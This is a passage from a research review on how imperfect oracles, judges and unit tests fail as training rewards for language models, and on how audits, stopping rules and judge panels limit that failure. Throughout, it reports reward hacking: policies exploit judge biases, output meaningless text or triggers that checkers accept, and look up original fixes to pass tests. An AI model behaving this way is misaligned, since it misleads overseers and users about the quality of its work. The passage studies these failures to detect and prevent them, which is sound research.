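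Small errors in a pilot can also become large errors in the prediction. Suppose $\alpha$ is 1 and a pilot ends at 16 candidates. The gain at that point is 0.90 if $\beta$ is 0.25 and 0.99 if $\beta$ is 0.20. Noise in the pilot could easily hide this difference, yet the best number of candidates is about 150 in the first case and about 1,400 in the second.

A more basic problem is that a larger search may produce a different kind of error, which a smooth fit can't rule out. As earlier sections explained, a fault in a tiny fraction of the highest scores can't be seen until the search is large enough to reach it, so an oracle that is accurate up to one budget may succeed or fail at a larger one.

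In later training runs, some failures began well after the start. Gupta and Joshi describe a study that planted eight biases in a judge. Policies began to exploit six of them after 68 to 478 steps, starting later on biases less related to the task, and never exploited the other two. With a checker for logic problems, reward and true performance diverged from about step 250. Huang and colleagues' fine-tuned mathematics judge failed at around iteration 450. A 200-step pilot would have given no warning of the last two failures.

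None of these runs directly tests the 2022 formulas, which describe reward models under smooth optimisation. But *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* warns that its curves may break down once models can manipulate the oracle deliberately. It therefore seems sensible to use a fitted curve to compare settings within the pilot's range, and to run a longer pilot before going much beyond it.

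### Stopping when the proxy gains slow down

In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024) derive a stopping rule from a bound, set beforehand, on how much the proxy can differ from the true reward. The rule needs no trusted marks during the run.

A policy can be described by a list of numbers $\eta$, which record how often it takes each action in each situation, with later steps counting for less. Its average total reward is then $\eta \cdot R$, where $R$ lists the reward for each action in each situation. Each policy's $\eta$ is a point in a region with flat walls, and optimising a reward means moving the point in that reward's direction. The angle $\theta$ between the directions of the proxy and the true reward measures how much they differ, leaving out any component that adds the same amount to every policy's total.

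Away from the walls, the point moves straight in the proxy's direction. This also raises the true reward as long as $\theta$ is below 90°. When the point hits a wall, it has to turn and slide along it, and the new direction may lower the true reward. The turn also slows the growth of the proxy, which is visible without any trusted marks. The rule is to stop at the first step for which

$$\frac{J_1(\pi_{i+1}) - J_1(\pi_i)}{\lVert \eta_{i+1} - \eta_i \rVert} < \sin\theta \,\lVert R_1 \rVert,$$

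where $J_1$ is the proxy's total and $R_1$ its direction.

To see why, let $\varphi$ be the angle between the step and the proxy's direction. The left side is then $\cos\varphi\,\lVert R_1\rVert$. The true reward's direction could be a further $\theta$ away from the step, so the step could lower the true reward once $\varphi + \theta$ exceeds 90°, or equivalently once $\cos\varphi < \sin\theta$. Optimisation should therefore stop when the proxy's growth per unit of movement falls below half its full rate if $\theta$ is 30°, or below 87% if $\theta$ is 60°.

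For example, suppose a delivery robot's plans differ only in speed $x$ and care $y$, speed can't exceed 1, and the proxy is $0.8x + 0.6y$. Once the robot reaches full speed, the optimiser can only add care, which raises the proxy by 0.6 per unit. If the true reward is within 30° of the proxy, more care can't lower the true reward, since 0.6 is above $\sin 30° = 0.5$. If it may be 45° away, the rule is to stop, since $\sin 45° \approx 0.71$ is above 0.6. The true reward could then be $0.99x - 0.14y$, which extra care would lower.

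Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule in small simulated environments, such as grids and random networks of states, where a program can compute the true reward. Without the rule, the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of 30,400 cases. With the rule and a correct angle, it never fell.

Stopping early lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the type and size of the environment. The rule stops as soon as any possible true reward within the angle might fall, even though most of the others would still be rising. The losses were smaller when the proxy was close to the true reward.

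The guarantee also requires the real angle to be within the bound. If it is larger, the result can be as bad as with no stopping rule. Estimating the angle takes a trusted oracle, such as an expert's judgement, so the rule still needs an oracle, but at the start. Computing $\eta$ is also impractical for a large model, and estimates from sampled behaviour may be noisy and take a lot of computation. The rule seems most useful for explaining why slowing gains are a warning sign.

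### What the training record cannot reveal

Trusted marks are expensive, so it would help if a program could detect reward hacking from the data that training already produces. Moya and colleagues prove that no program can guarantee this, even with a record of every question, output and verdict, as well as the policy's parameters, probabilities and gradients.

The proof compares two possible worlds with the same oracle, one where every output it accepts is right and one where some are wrong.

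1. Training begins with the same policy and the same random numbers in both worlds, so the records start out identical.
2. Suppose they are identical up to some step. The training program sees only the record, so it picks the same question and samples the same output. The oracle gives the same verdict, and the program makes the same update. The records are therefore identical after the next step too.
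3. A monitor that reads only the record must give the same answer in both worlds. If it raises an alarm, this is a false alarm in the first world. If it stays silent, it misses the wrong outputs in the second.

The records vary with the random numbers, but they have the same probability distribution in both worlds. The monitor's detection rate therefore equals its false alarm rate.

Knowing that some accepted outputs are wrong doesn't reveal which ones. Both the full leap-year rule and the short program that checks only whether the year is divisible by four pass the three tests. The full rule is right for a user working with modern dates, and the short program is right for the historian of medieval documents. The training record is the same for both users, so whatever a monitor concludes about the short program is wrong for one of them.

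The same example shows why the record can't guide a repair. An update that makes the short program rarer and the full rule more common helps the first user and harms the historian. No method that uses only the record can guarantee fewer wrong outputs without risking fewer right ones. This includes a penalty for drifting from the starting policy, because that penalty depends only on the policy.

The results rest on these assumptions:

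- The oracle's verdicts are the only information about correctness in the record.
- The oracle, the supply of questions, the starting policy and the training method are the same in both worlds.
- The oracle accepts every right output. (Allowing false rejections adds more possible worlds, so the impossibility remains.)
- Nothing known about the task rules out either world.
- For the results on identification and repair, the policy must sometimes produce both right outputs and accepted wrong ones. The result on repair also assumes that training changes their probabilities smoothly.

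The fourth assumption fails most often in practice. An engineer who reads a program that lists 2000 and 2024 knows it isn't a calendar rule. When Huang and colleagues' policy began to submit meaningless text, anybody who looked at the outputs could have seen the problem. The theorem allows for such discoveries, because the reader brings knowledge of the task that isn't in the verdicts. But it rules out a general-purpose alarm that works from reward curves and gradients alone, however much data it has.

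### What audited answers add

An audit supplies the missing information by showing whether a particular accepted answer is right. If a trusted oracle marks the short leap-year program wrong, the trainer can rule out the medieval goal and knows which program to discourage.

Moya and colleagues build a correction to training from such marks. Let $g$ be the direction that raises the acceptance rate fastest, and $h$ the direction that most increases the probability of the wrong answers found in the audit. The trainer adds to each update

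$$u = -\lambda\left(h - \frac{h \cdot g}{\lVert g \rVert^2}\,g\right),$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength. This pushes against the wrong answers, after removing the part of the push that would change the acceptance rate. Every accepted answer is either right or wrong, so if the correction leaves total acceptance alone, whatever it takes from the wrong answers goes to the right ones. The guarantee covers small steps and requires the audited errors to represent the rest well enough. The correction must also be strong enough to outweigh the reward for wrong answers.

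They tested this with Qwen2-0.5B, a very small language model, which had to replace the digits in a sequence according to given rules. The oracle checked only the last two digits. Each question also contained a hint that had the correct last two digits but a wrong beginning, so the model could pass by copying it. The table gives results on new questions after 20 rounds of training.

| Share of accepted answers audited | Answers fully correct |
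|---|---|
| none | 2.2% |
| one quarter, at random | 95.2% |
| all | 97.2% |

Without audits, the oracle accepted 99.4% of answers, so the score alone would have suggested a near-perfect result.

A quarter of the marks worked almost as well as all of them, but this task made that easier. The main way to cheat was to copy the hint, so each audited case gave the model information about all the others. An oracle with hundreds of unrelated flaws would probably need many more marks.

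Results from other settings are less encouraging. Gupta and Joshi report that when a policy's reward came from its own majority answers, using true labels for 20% of the problems prevented collapse if those problems were well chosen, but not if they were chosen at random. In the arithmetic experiments of Egashira and colleagues, using the exact checker on every tenth step turned plateaus into delays. Preventing collapse required using it on every second step, and even then the policy kept producing the trigger.

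### A signal that needs no marks

One result seems to conflict with the impossibility theorem. Mahmoud and colleagues propose the self-internalisation gap, a measure that uses only the policy's own probabilities. Its correlation with the panel's marks was between 0.91 and 0.97 within each of the four main runs.

The measure compares the policy with and without the rubric in its instructions. For each of 300 questions, the policy sees the rubric and writes ten answers. A program then computes the average log-probability per token (a word or part of a word) that the same policy gives each answer with the rubric, $\ell_{\text{with}}$, and without it, $\ell_{\text{without}}$. The gap is the average of

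$$\Delta = \ell_{\text{without}} - \ell_{\text{with}}.$$

If these are −1.4 and −0.9, the gap is −0.5, so a typical token is about 1.6 times as likely with the rubric as without it. As the policy learns to follow the rubric without seeing it in the prompt, the gap should shrink towards zero.

With the strong judge, the gap kept shrinking until the end. With the weak judge, it stopped shrinking or began to widen partway through, within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's marks. For all three policy sizes, the checkpoint chosen by the gap had a mark within 0.13% of the panel's best. Answer length can't explain the pattern, because answers grew most in the weak-judge runs, where the gap stalled.

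The peaks are better evidence than the correlations, because any two quantities that mostly rise during training will be highly correlated. Each setting also had only one run.

The measure avoids the impossibility result by assuming that the policy, when shown the rubric, writes good answers throughout training. If training damaged those answers too, the gap between them and ordinary answers could close because both had become equally bad. Mahmoud and colleagues checked this in the weak-judge runs by having the panel mark answers written with the rubric at ten checkpoints. The average mark stayed between 0.75 and 0.83 in medicine and between 0.65 and 0.69 in science, far above the marks for ordinary answers. Measuring the gap day to day doesn't require marks, but the evidence that it can be trusted came from the panel.

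The assumption also means that the gap measures progress towards answers that satisfy the rubric, so it can't show what the rubric leaves out. In the medical run with the strong judge, the gap kept improving to the end and so gave no reason to stop training. Yet the panel, judging without the rubric, preferred the untrained model.

### Verdicts on better answers

Even an accurate estimate of an oracle's errors applies only to the kind of output that was audited. Zhou, Xu and colleagues measured how much this matters for language models that judge answers without a key in *Variation in Verification* (2025). They had 15 models check one another's work in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning.

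On the same set of problems, the judge Qwen2.5-72B accepted 32% of the wrong mathematical solutions written by Llama-3.1-8B, but 83% of those written by the stronger Qwen3-32B. Weak models tend to make visible mistakes, such as contradicting themselves, while strong models more often make one early mistake and then reason consistently from it, so the wrong solution looks sound.

This can cancel the benefit of a better policy. Suppose the judge accepts 90% of right answers. If half the answers are right and the false acceptance rate is 32%, then 74% of accepted answers are right. If the policy improves until 70% of its answers are right, but the false acceptance rate rises to 83%, that 74% falls to 72%.

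Zhou and colleagues compared different models, not one policy at different points in training, so Gupta and Joshi present the same drift in checkers with an answer key as a hypothesis. But they cite a measurement taken during training for a weaker oracle, which rewarded agreement with the policy's own majority answer. The share of correct rewards fell from about 80% to 48% within roughly 260 steps while the reward kept rising. Drift isn't inevitable, though, since in Zhang's runs with leaky tests the share of wrongly rewarded programs did not grow over 800 steps.

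Retraining the oracle on the policy's latest outputs is one response to drift. The reinforcement-learning formula in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* implies that covering a distance $d$ in $k$ equal stages, with a new reward model for each, adds $\beta d \log k$ to the true score. This assumes that the coefficients stay the same at every stage, which the study did not test. Retraining also does not change the part of the loss that $\alpha$ captures.

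### How many answers to audit

Suppose an auditor wants to be 95% confident that an oracle's false acceptance rate is below 1%. If the rate were 1% or higher, the chance that the oracle would reject all of $n$ randomly chosen wrong answers would be at most $0.99^n$. Setting this to 5% gives

$$n = \frac{\log 0.05}{\log 0.99} \approx 298.1,$$

so the auditor needs 299 wrong answers, and the oracle must reject every one. If it accepts one, the auditor needs 473 in total to support the same claim. A bound of 5% takes 59 wrong answers and a bound of 0.1% takes 2,995, so the number is roughly three divided by the bound.

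The 299 answers must all be wrong, because the false acceptance rate is the share of wrong answers that are accepted. If the policy is right 90% of the time, the trusted oracle has to mark about 3,000 answers to find 299 wrong ones. Marking 299 accepted answers and finding no mistakes shows instead that fewer than 1% of accepted answers are wrong, which may be more useful to somebody who only wants to use the answers.

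Both calculations assume that the trusted oracle makes no mistakes and that the sample is random. Even if both hold, a 1% false acceptance rate lets through many errors in a large training run. If half of the 5.3 million outputs in the DeepSeek-R1 run had been wrong, an oracle with that rate would have rewarded about 26,000 of them.

The bound no longer applies once the policy changes, because it covers only the wrong answers that the audited policy tends to write. Suppose one wrong answer in a thousand contains a trigger that the oracle always accepts. A sample of 299 wrong answers has a 74% chance of missing the trigger, and the bound still holds because the trigger adds only 0.1 percentage points to the false acceptance rate. But if training puts the trigger in every wrong answer, the rate rises to 100%. If the auditor knows that no wrong answer's share of all wrong answers has grown more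 than tenfold, the 1% bound becomes 10%. Without such a limit, the old sample gives no bound for the new policy.

*Audit-First VAPO* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) builds this expiry into training. Its system has a list of rules for deciding which verdicts to use, which to send to a second verifier and which to ignore. The system records each rule's decisions on a sample before comparing them with trusted labels. It adopts a rule only if the labels show, after allowing for chance, that few of the updates the rule lets through would push the policy in the wrong direction. If no rule qualifies, the system makes no updates. It needs a new sample whenever the verifier or the policy that generates the answers changes.

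The certificate held in 57 of 60 runs with various kinds of verifier error. In the main test, 7.0% of the updates let through were harmful, against a target of at most 8%, but the system used only 41% of the proposed updates. The margin for chance is also wide, because it has to cover several quantities at once and decisions that affect one another. With a single rule and 95% confidence, reducing the margin to one percentage point would take about 20,500 labels.

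Repeated audits also need stricter standards, since each one is another chance to be wrong. Hu and colleagues divide the permitted chance of error among the stages in advance. If a training run has 20 checkpoints and the auditor wants 95% confidence overall, each checkpoint is allowed only a 0.25% chance of error. To show that the false acceptance rate is below 1%, the auditor must then test the oracle on 597 wrong answers per checkpoint, or about 12,000 over the run, and the oracle must accept none of them.

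## What better oracles cost, and when a cheap one is enough

Few projects can afford to have experts check 12,000 wrong answers during one training run, so most have to give up some quality for availability. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), a report on training coding agents by the Qwen team at the Chinese company Alibaba, describes this trade using three properties. Scalability is whether the oracle can supply verdicts cheaply in the numbers that training needs. Faithfulness is how much of the user's intent the verdicts reflect. Robustness is whether they stay accurate on unusual or adversarial outputs while the policy improves. The team argues that most oracles have only two of the three:

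| Oracle | Scalable | Faithful | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| unit tests | yes | no, they cover a thin layer of intent | relatively |
| language-model judge | yes | yes | no, a stronger model can exploit it |
| human expert | no | yes | yes |

Unit tests deserve less credit than "relatively" implies. The team used them to train Qwen-Turbo, one of its own models, to repair software, and many attempts passed the tests by looking up the original repair. In another run, a monitor examined the commands, network requests and edits in each attempt and reduced the reward when it found such a shortcut. The table gives averages over three sets of repair tasks.

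| Share of attempts | Tests alone | Tests and monitor |
|---|---|---|
| passed without a flagged shortcut | 40.2% | 60.5% |
| passed with a flagged shortcut | 28.6% | 0.6% |
| passed in total | 68.8% | 61.1% |

The total pass rate fell, so anyone looking only at the test results would have thought the monitor made the model worse. But the monitor also determined which passes counted as shortcuts in these figures, so any trick it didn't detect was counted as a legitimate pass.

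The team kept adding new shortcuts to the monitor's list as the model found them. They concluded that no fixed reward stays effective as models improve, and that developers must keep rebuilding their oracles.

In *Proof-Carrying Cognition*, Malireddy and Karmakar (2026) point out that proof kernels are sound, robust and take little compute, but only work for claims that people can state formally. Running a program can be just as dependable when the tests cover the whole goal. In a small programming task where they did, selecting programs by running them raised the average score from 0.08 with one candidate to 0.83 with 2,048. When a learned judge selected the programs, the average score peaked at around 512 candidates and then fell to 0.10.

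*The Verification Horizon* also cites Rice's theorem, which says that no procedure can correctly answer a non-trivial question about behaviour for every possible program. But the theorem doesn't rule out an exact check for a particular task, such as running a leap-year function on 400 fixed years with a time limit.

### Partial versions of expensive oracles

The Qwen team's judge for web pages is a compromise between cost and coverage. Screenshots and source code don't show whether a menu opens or a form works. An agent could check this by trying out each page step by step, but it would be expensive, and its mistakes would accumulate. The team instead has a model write all the clicks and keystrokes in advance. A browser carries them out, and a judge examines frames from the recording along with the code. Training with this judge as the reward produced better pages than training with either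 of two judges that didn't interact with the page. Those two judges also gave higher scores to longer code, so the model being trained learned to write longer code.

Better instructions can also improve a judge at almost no cost, up to a point. For large programming projects, the team's judge initially picked the best of up to four candidates on 58% of tasks. After the team rewrote the judge's instructions several times, this rose to 67%, but a further version with more detailed rules lowered it to 60%.

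Human verdicts are much cheaper when they are a by-product of ordinary use. One study collected about 536,000 exchanges between software engineers and a coding assistant. Excluding opening requests, 20.0% of the engineers' replies were negative about the assistant's work, 3.5% were positive and the rest were neutral. A model trained with these signals solved 59.8% of SWE-bench Verified, compared with 54.2% for one trained on the same conversations without them. However, a language model decided which replies were negative, so the method reintroduces some of a learned judge's errors.

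### The price of a weaker correlation

Extra candidates can make up for a less accurate oracle, and under simple assumptions we can calculate how many it takes. Suppose quality $G$ and score $P$ are jointly Gaussian, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and their correlation is $r$. Then

$$G = rP + \sqrt{1-r^2}\,Z,$$

where $Z$ is independent of the score and averages zero. Choosing the highest score doesn't favour any value of $Z$, so the expected quality of the winner is $r$ times the expected highest score. For large $N$, the highest of $N$ scores is about $\sqrt{2\ln N}$. A perfect oracle has $r = 1$, so to match its best of $N$ with $N'$ candidates we need

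$$r\sqrt{2\ln N'} = \sqrt{2\ln N}, \qquad\text{which gives}\qquad N' = N^{1/r^2}.$$

At $r = 0.5$, matching a perfect oracle's best of 16 would take $16^4$, or about 65,000 candidates. Malireddy and Karmakar, who derive this formula, found that it greatly overstates the price at small $N$, because $\sqrt{2\ln N}$ is a poor approximation there. The exact expected maximum gives much lower figures:

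| Correlation | Candidates by the formula | Candidates needed | Break-even price of a trusted verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 31 | 25 | 0.6 candidates |
| 0.7 | 287 | 104 | 5.5 candidates |
| 0.5 | 65,536 | about 2,900 | about 180 candidates |

The last column assumes that the cheap oracle's verdicts are free, and that the trusted oracle is perfect and must check all 16 candidates. At a correlation of 0.7, the trusted oracle is worth paying for if one of its verdicts costs less than generating 5.5 more candidates. If a candidate costs ten cents and an expert's verdict costs 50 dollars, even the oracle with a correlation of 0.5 is the cheaper choice.

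This holds only in the Gaussian model, where a poor oracle slows improvement but never reverses it. If the oracle's errors are heavy-tailed or larger for bad outputs, even an unlimited number of candidates may not be enough.

### A test with real judges

Malireddy and Karmakar tested the law on real programs, using criteria they had fixed in advance. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote at least 32 programs for each problem, and two language models acted as judges, scoring the programs without running them. The researchers then ran the unit tests and divided the true score of each judge's choice by that of the best program. According to the law, this ratio should roughly equal the correlation between the judge's scores and the true scores. For the weaker judge on MBPP, the correlation was about 0.12, but the ratio was 0.74 with 32 candidates.

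Part of the explanation is that the judge gave many programs nearly the same high score. This lowers the linear correlation even if the judge ranks the best programs first, but best-of-N uses only the ranking. Malireddy and Karmakar therefore estimated the relationship from ranks and simulated selection with the real distribution of program quality. On 21 problems, their predictions had a median error of about 4 percentage points, compared with 79 for the linear law.

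The comparison also exaggerates how badly the law failed. The law describes the gain over a random choice, while the measured ratio is based on the whole score, so even a judge that chose at random would have a ratio above zero.

In an artificial programming language, the law failed in the other direction. The ratio was only 0.32 with 4,096 candidates, although the correlation was about 0.5, and using ranks did not fully correct the prediction. A single correlation is therefore a poor basis for a budget, and measuring the best-of-N curve directly on a small sample makes more sense.

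A stronger judge was somewhat more resistant to selection. As the number of candidates on MBPP rose from 2 to 32, the weaker judge's ratio fell from 0.84 to 0.73, while Claude Sonnet 4.6's fell only from 0.86 to 0.82, a drop that could be due to chance.

### Mixing in a trusted oracle

Using the trusted oracle for only some of the verdicts also saves money. In the arithmetic experiments of Egashira and colleagues, using it on one step in ten mostly prevented plateaus and took 12,800 exact verdicts per run. Using it on every second step also prevented collapse, but took 64,000.

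The trigger usually survived because a policy that includes it and also answers correctly gets full reward from both checkers. Once every output contains the trigger, the flawed checker accepts everything, and the model learns only from the steps scored by the exact checker. The model ends up able to do arithmetic but still produces the trigger needlessly, and most of the computing used for the steps scored by the flawed checker is wasted.

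Trusted verdicts can be more useful if they are used to correct the cheap oracle. Malireddy and Karmakar trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to write Python, using a very simple reward model based only on surface features of the code. In one run they left the reward model unchanged. In two others they retrained it every 25 steps on a tenth of the recent outputs, labelled either by running the tests or by a language model. A fourth run used the tests themselves as the reward.

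| Source of the reward | Reward at the end | True reward at the end | Highest true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| unchanged reward model | 0.615 | 0.063 | 0.617 |
| retrained on a language model's labels | 0.530 | 0.288 | 0.635 |
| retrained on test results | 0.528 | 0.397 | 0.665 |
| tests on every output | 0.460 | 0.460 | 0.687 |

Retraining on test results preserved 86% of the final true reward with about a tenth of the test runs. But these are single runs, and all four ended well below their peaks. Errors in the reward can't explain the whole decline, because the run with real tests declined too. The audited outputs were also a poor way to detect drift, because the size of the errors found in them was almost unrelated to how far the reward had drifted from the truth.

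It isn't clear which outputs to send to the trusted oracle. In the artificial language, 300 labels on the programs that the cheap oracle ranked highest improved it more than 3,000 labels on random programs did. On real Python problems this advantage disappeared, and Malireddy and Karmakar could not establish why.

### Rechecking only the rejections

A second check takes less work if it covers only the verdicts most likely to be wrong. Rule-based mathematics checkers seldom accept a wrong answer but often reject right ones. In *TinyV*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) examined 226,000 answers that one such checker had rejected and found that 38.5% were correct. They counted an answer as correct only if two language models agreed it was, and a manual review of 200 such cases found one mistake.

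They then trained TinyV, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, to reconsider rejected answers during reinforcement learning. It added only 6% to the cost of training. The table shows the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B after training with each oracle.

| Test | Rules alone | Rules and TinyV |
|---|---|---|
| HardVerify-Math | 58.6% | 68.7% |
| average of three other tests | 49.5% | 49.7% |

Nearly all of the gain came from HardVerify-Math, a set of 250 questions whose answers are hard to check by rule. A second model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, gained 6.4 points on it and 1.6 on the other tests. The training questions were also ones on which the rules had rejected right answers, so the gain would probably be smaller with an ordinary training set.

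A second check that reviews only the answers the rules reject can add false acceptances but can't remove them. Suppose 400 of 1,000 answers are right, and the rules accept 344 of these and no wrong answers. If the second check accepts 45 of the other 56 right answers and 5% of the 600 wrong ones, the false acceptance rate rises from zero to 5%. $J$ still improves, from 0.86 to 0.92, but it is reliable only when errors are random, and a small model's errors may be exploitable.

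Xu and colleagues don't report TinyV's rate of new false acceptances in their main results. This omission is serious because Huang and colleagues' run that collapsed used the same design, in which a small fine-tuned judge reviews what the rules have rejected. TinyV returns a verdict without first writing out its reasoning, which may make it harder to fool, but that needs testing. Gupta and Joshi note that researchers have tested most remedies for verifier errors against only one kind of error.

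If false acceptances are the main concern, the second check should cover the accepted answers instead. This takes especially few checks when right answers are rare. When only 10 of 1,000 candidates were right, the earlier oracle that accepted 2% of wrong answers passed about 30, so a trusted oracle could find the 10 by checking those 30.

### Why nine judges are worth about two

Adding more judges helps only to the extent that they make different mistakes. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured this with nine language models from seven developers. The models judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and the trusted answer was the majority view of 100 people.

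Suppose $k$ judges have errors of equal variance and an average pairwise correlation of $\bar\phi$. The variance of their average error is then $(1 + (k-1)\bar\phi)/k$ times that of one judge. The number of independent judges that would give the same variance is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\bar\phi}.$$

On the main dataset the correlation was 0.391, so nine judges were equivalent to 2.18 independent ones. Five judges were already equivalent to 1.96, and at the same correlation no number of judges could be equivalent to more than $1/0.391$, or about 2.6.

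The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. Independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. On two other datasets, the best single judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points, although identifying that judge required the trusted answers. Even when all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time.

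Using judges from different companies hardly helped, since the three most similar pairs of judges all came from different developers. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors more alike. More sophisticated ways of weighting the votes closed at most 11% of the gap to independent judges, except for one unstable method that helped on one dataset and hurt on another.

Some of these shared errors may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences, because Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagreed. But ambiguity doesn't explain all of them, since the nine judges were still worth only 2.67 independent ones on items where at least 80% of people agreed. The judges were older models, such as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and they chose between fixed options, so the result may not hold for current models or for marking long answers.

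### What repair costs

Instead of adding oracles, evaluators can repair the one they already use. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) made task-specific repairs to 391 of the 731 tasks in a widely used programming set and retired another 89, which together make up about two thirds of the set.

Two AI audits flagged 200 tasks. Twenty-three engineers then spent 404 hours reviewing the flags, about two hours per task, and found that 45 tasks had been flagged wrongly. When they rewrote a task's instructions, a second engineer who had seen neither the original task nor its solution had to solve it using only the new instructions. The repair counted only if the second engineer's solution passed the tests.

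Most of the defects made the oracle reject good work. Some tests required behaviour missing from the instructions, and some grading scripts failed for unrelated reasons. In 34 tasks, the main defect was insufficient tests. The engineers did not write new tests, so they retired 33 of these tasks and repaired the other by adding a single assertion. The 404 hours of work thus went much further in reducing false rejections than in closing loopholes, which may explain why Rajan could still get wrong repairs past the tests on 23 of 100 tasks.

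A stronger model can also reveal old defects. One of the audits examined solutions by leading models that the tests had rejected, and it found problems in 39 tasks that the other audit, which relied on reading the files, had missed. This supports the Qwen team's advice to revisit oracles as models improve, even if some oracles don't need it.

Repairing flawed tasks doesn't always improve training. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, audited SWE-Gym, a collection of tasks for training coding agents. In a sample of the original tasks, tests rejected correct solutions for 74% of the tasks that a nine-billion-parameter model never solved, compared with 20% of those it sometimes solved.

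Training the same model on 512 audited tasks instead of 512 original ones of matching difficulty raised its score by 2.4 points on SWE-bench Verified and 2.7 on SWE-bench Pro, averaged over three runs. Just dropping the never-solved tasks gave no such gain, because nearly every attempt at them failed and so they had taught the model almost nothing. The harmful tasks were the flawed ones that the model sometimes solved, since they rewarded it for guessing details that the instructions left out.

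Zhang and colleagues also added tests to catch wrong repairs. At least 26% of passing repairs were wrong, and the new tests caught about a quarter of these, but scores on new tasks did not detectably change. The hardened MBPP tests had a similarly small effect. False acceptances could still do harm in a longer run or with a model that searches for them. But for ordinary training on tasks like these, fixing tests that reject good work seems a better use of a limited budget.

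### When a cheap oracle is enough

A cheap oracle is often good enough when the optimiser applies little pressure. In the Gaussian model, if an oracle's scores have a correlation of 0.5 with true quality, it takes about 31 candidates to match a perfect oracle's best of 4, and about 2,900 to match its best of 16. An editor who picks one of four drafts therefore has much less to gain from a perfect judge than a company that searches through thousands. A long training run applies far more pressure than choosing among a few drafts, so an oracle that works well for that choice may be a poor reward.

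Errors also matter less when the optimiser can't exploit them. A wrong entry in an answer key rewards a wrong answer to one question, and the policy has no control over which questions it gets. Such errors can still do harm. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which replacing all the answers in a training set with a model's wrong ones lowered accuracy on MATH-500 by 9 points. A model upgrade is a reason to repeat the audit, because a stronger optimiser may exploit errors that a weaker one couldn't. Rajan's stronger attacker, for example, got past tests that had stopped a weaker one.

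Gaps in an oracle may do little harm if they don't change the ranking, but that depends on what is being ranked. The Qwen team used a rubric to compare eight models on 671 web-design tasks. Stricter instructions lowered the scores but didn't change the order of the models, which had a rank correlation of 0.81 to 0.91 with human judgements. Yet the rubric judge agreed with people on only 34% to 41% of individual comparisons. It may therefore be good enough for choosing a model, where errors average out over hundreds of tasks, but not for choosing between two pages. An oracle used for training must also not omit qualities that compete with the ones it rewards, because the policy will give up the omitted ones.

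The final consideration is what happens after a mistake. A trusted check on an accepted output is worth its price if

$$\text{cost of the check} < \text{chance that the output is wrong} \times \text{loss if it is}.$$

If 5% of accepted programs are wrong and reviewing a program takes an hour, review is worthwhile only if a wrong program would create more than 20 hours of work. A website change that someone can undo in ten minutes doesn't justify a review, but a program that could delete customer records might.

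This calculation assumes that somebody will notice the mistake in time to undo it. A team can go back to an earlier version of a policy only if it has saved one and has some evidence besides the oracle's score that the newer version is worse. Doctors who prescribed encainide and flecainide could see that their patients' heartbeats had improved, but only a trial that counted deaths showed that the drugs were killing people.
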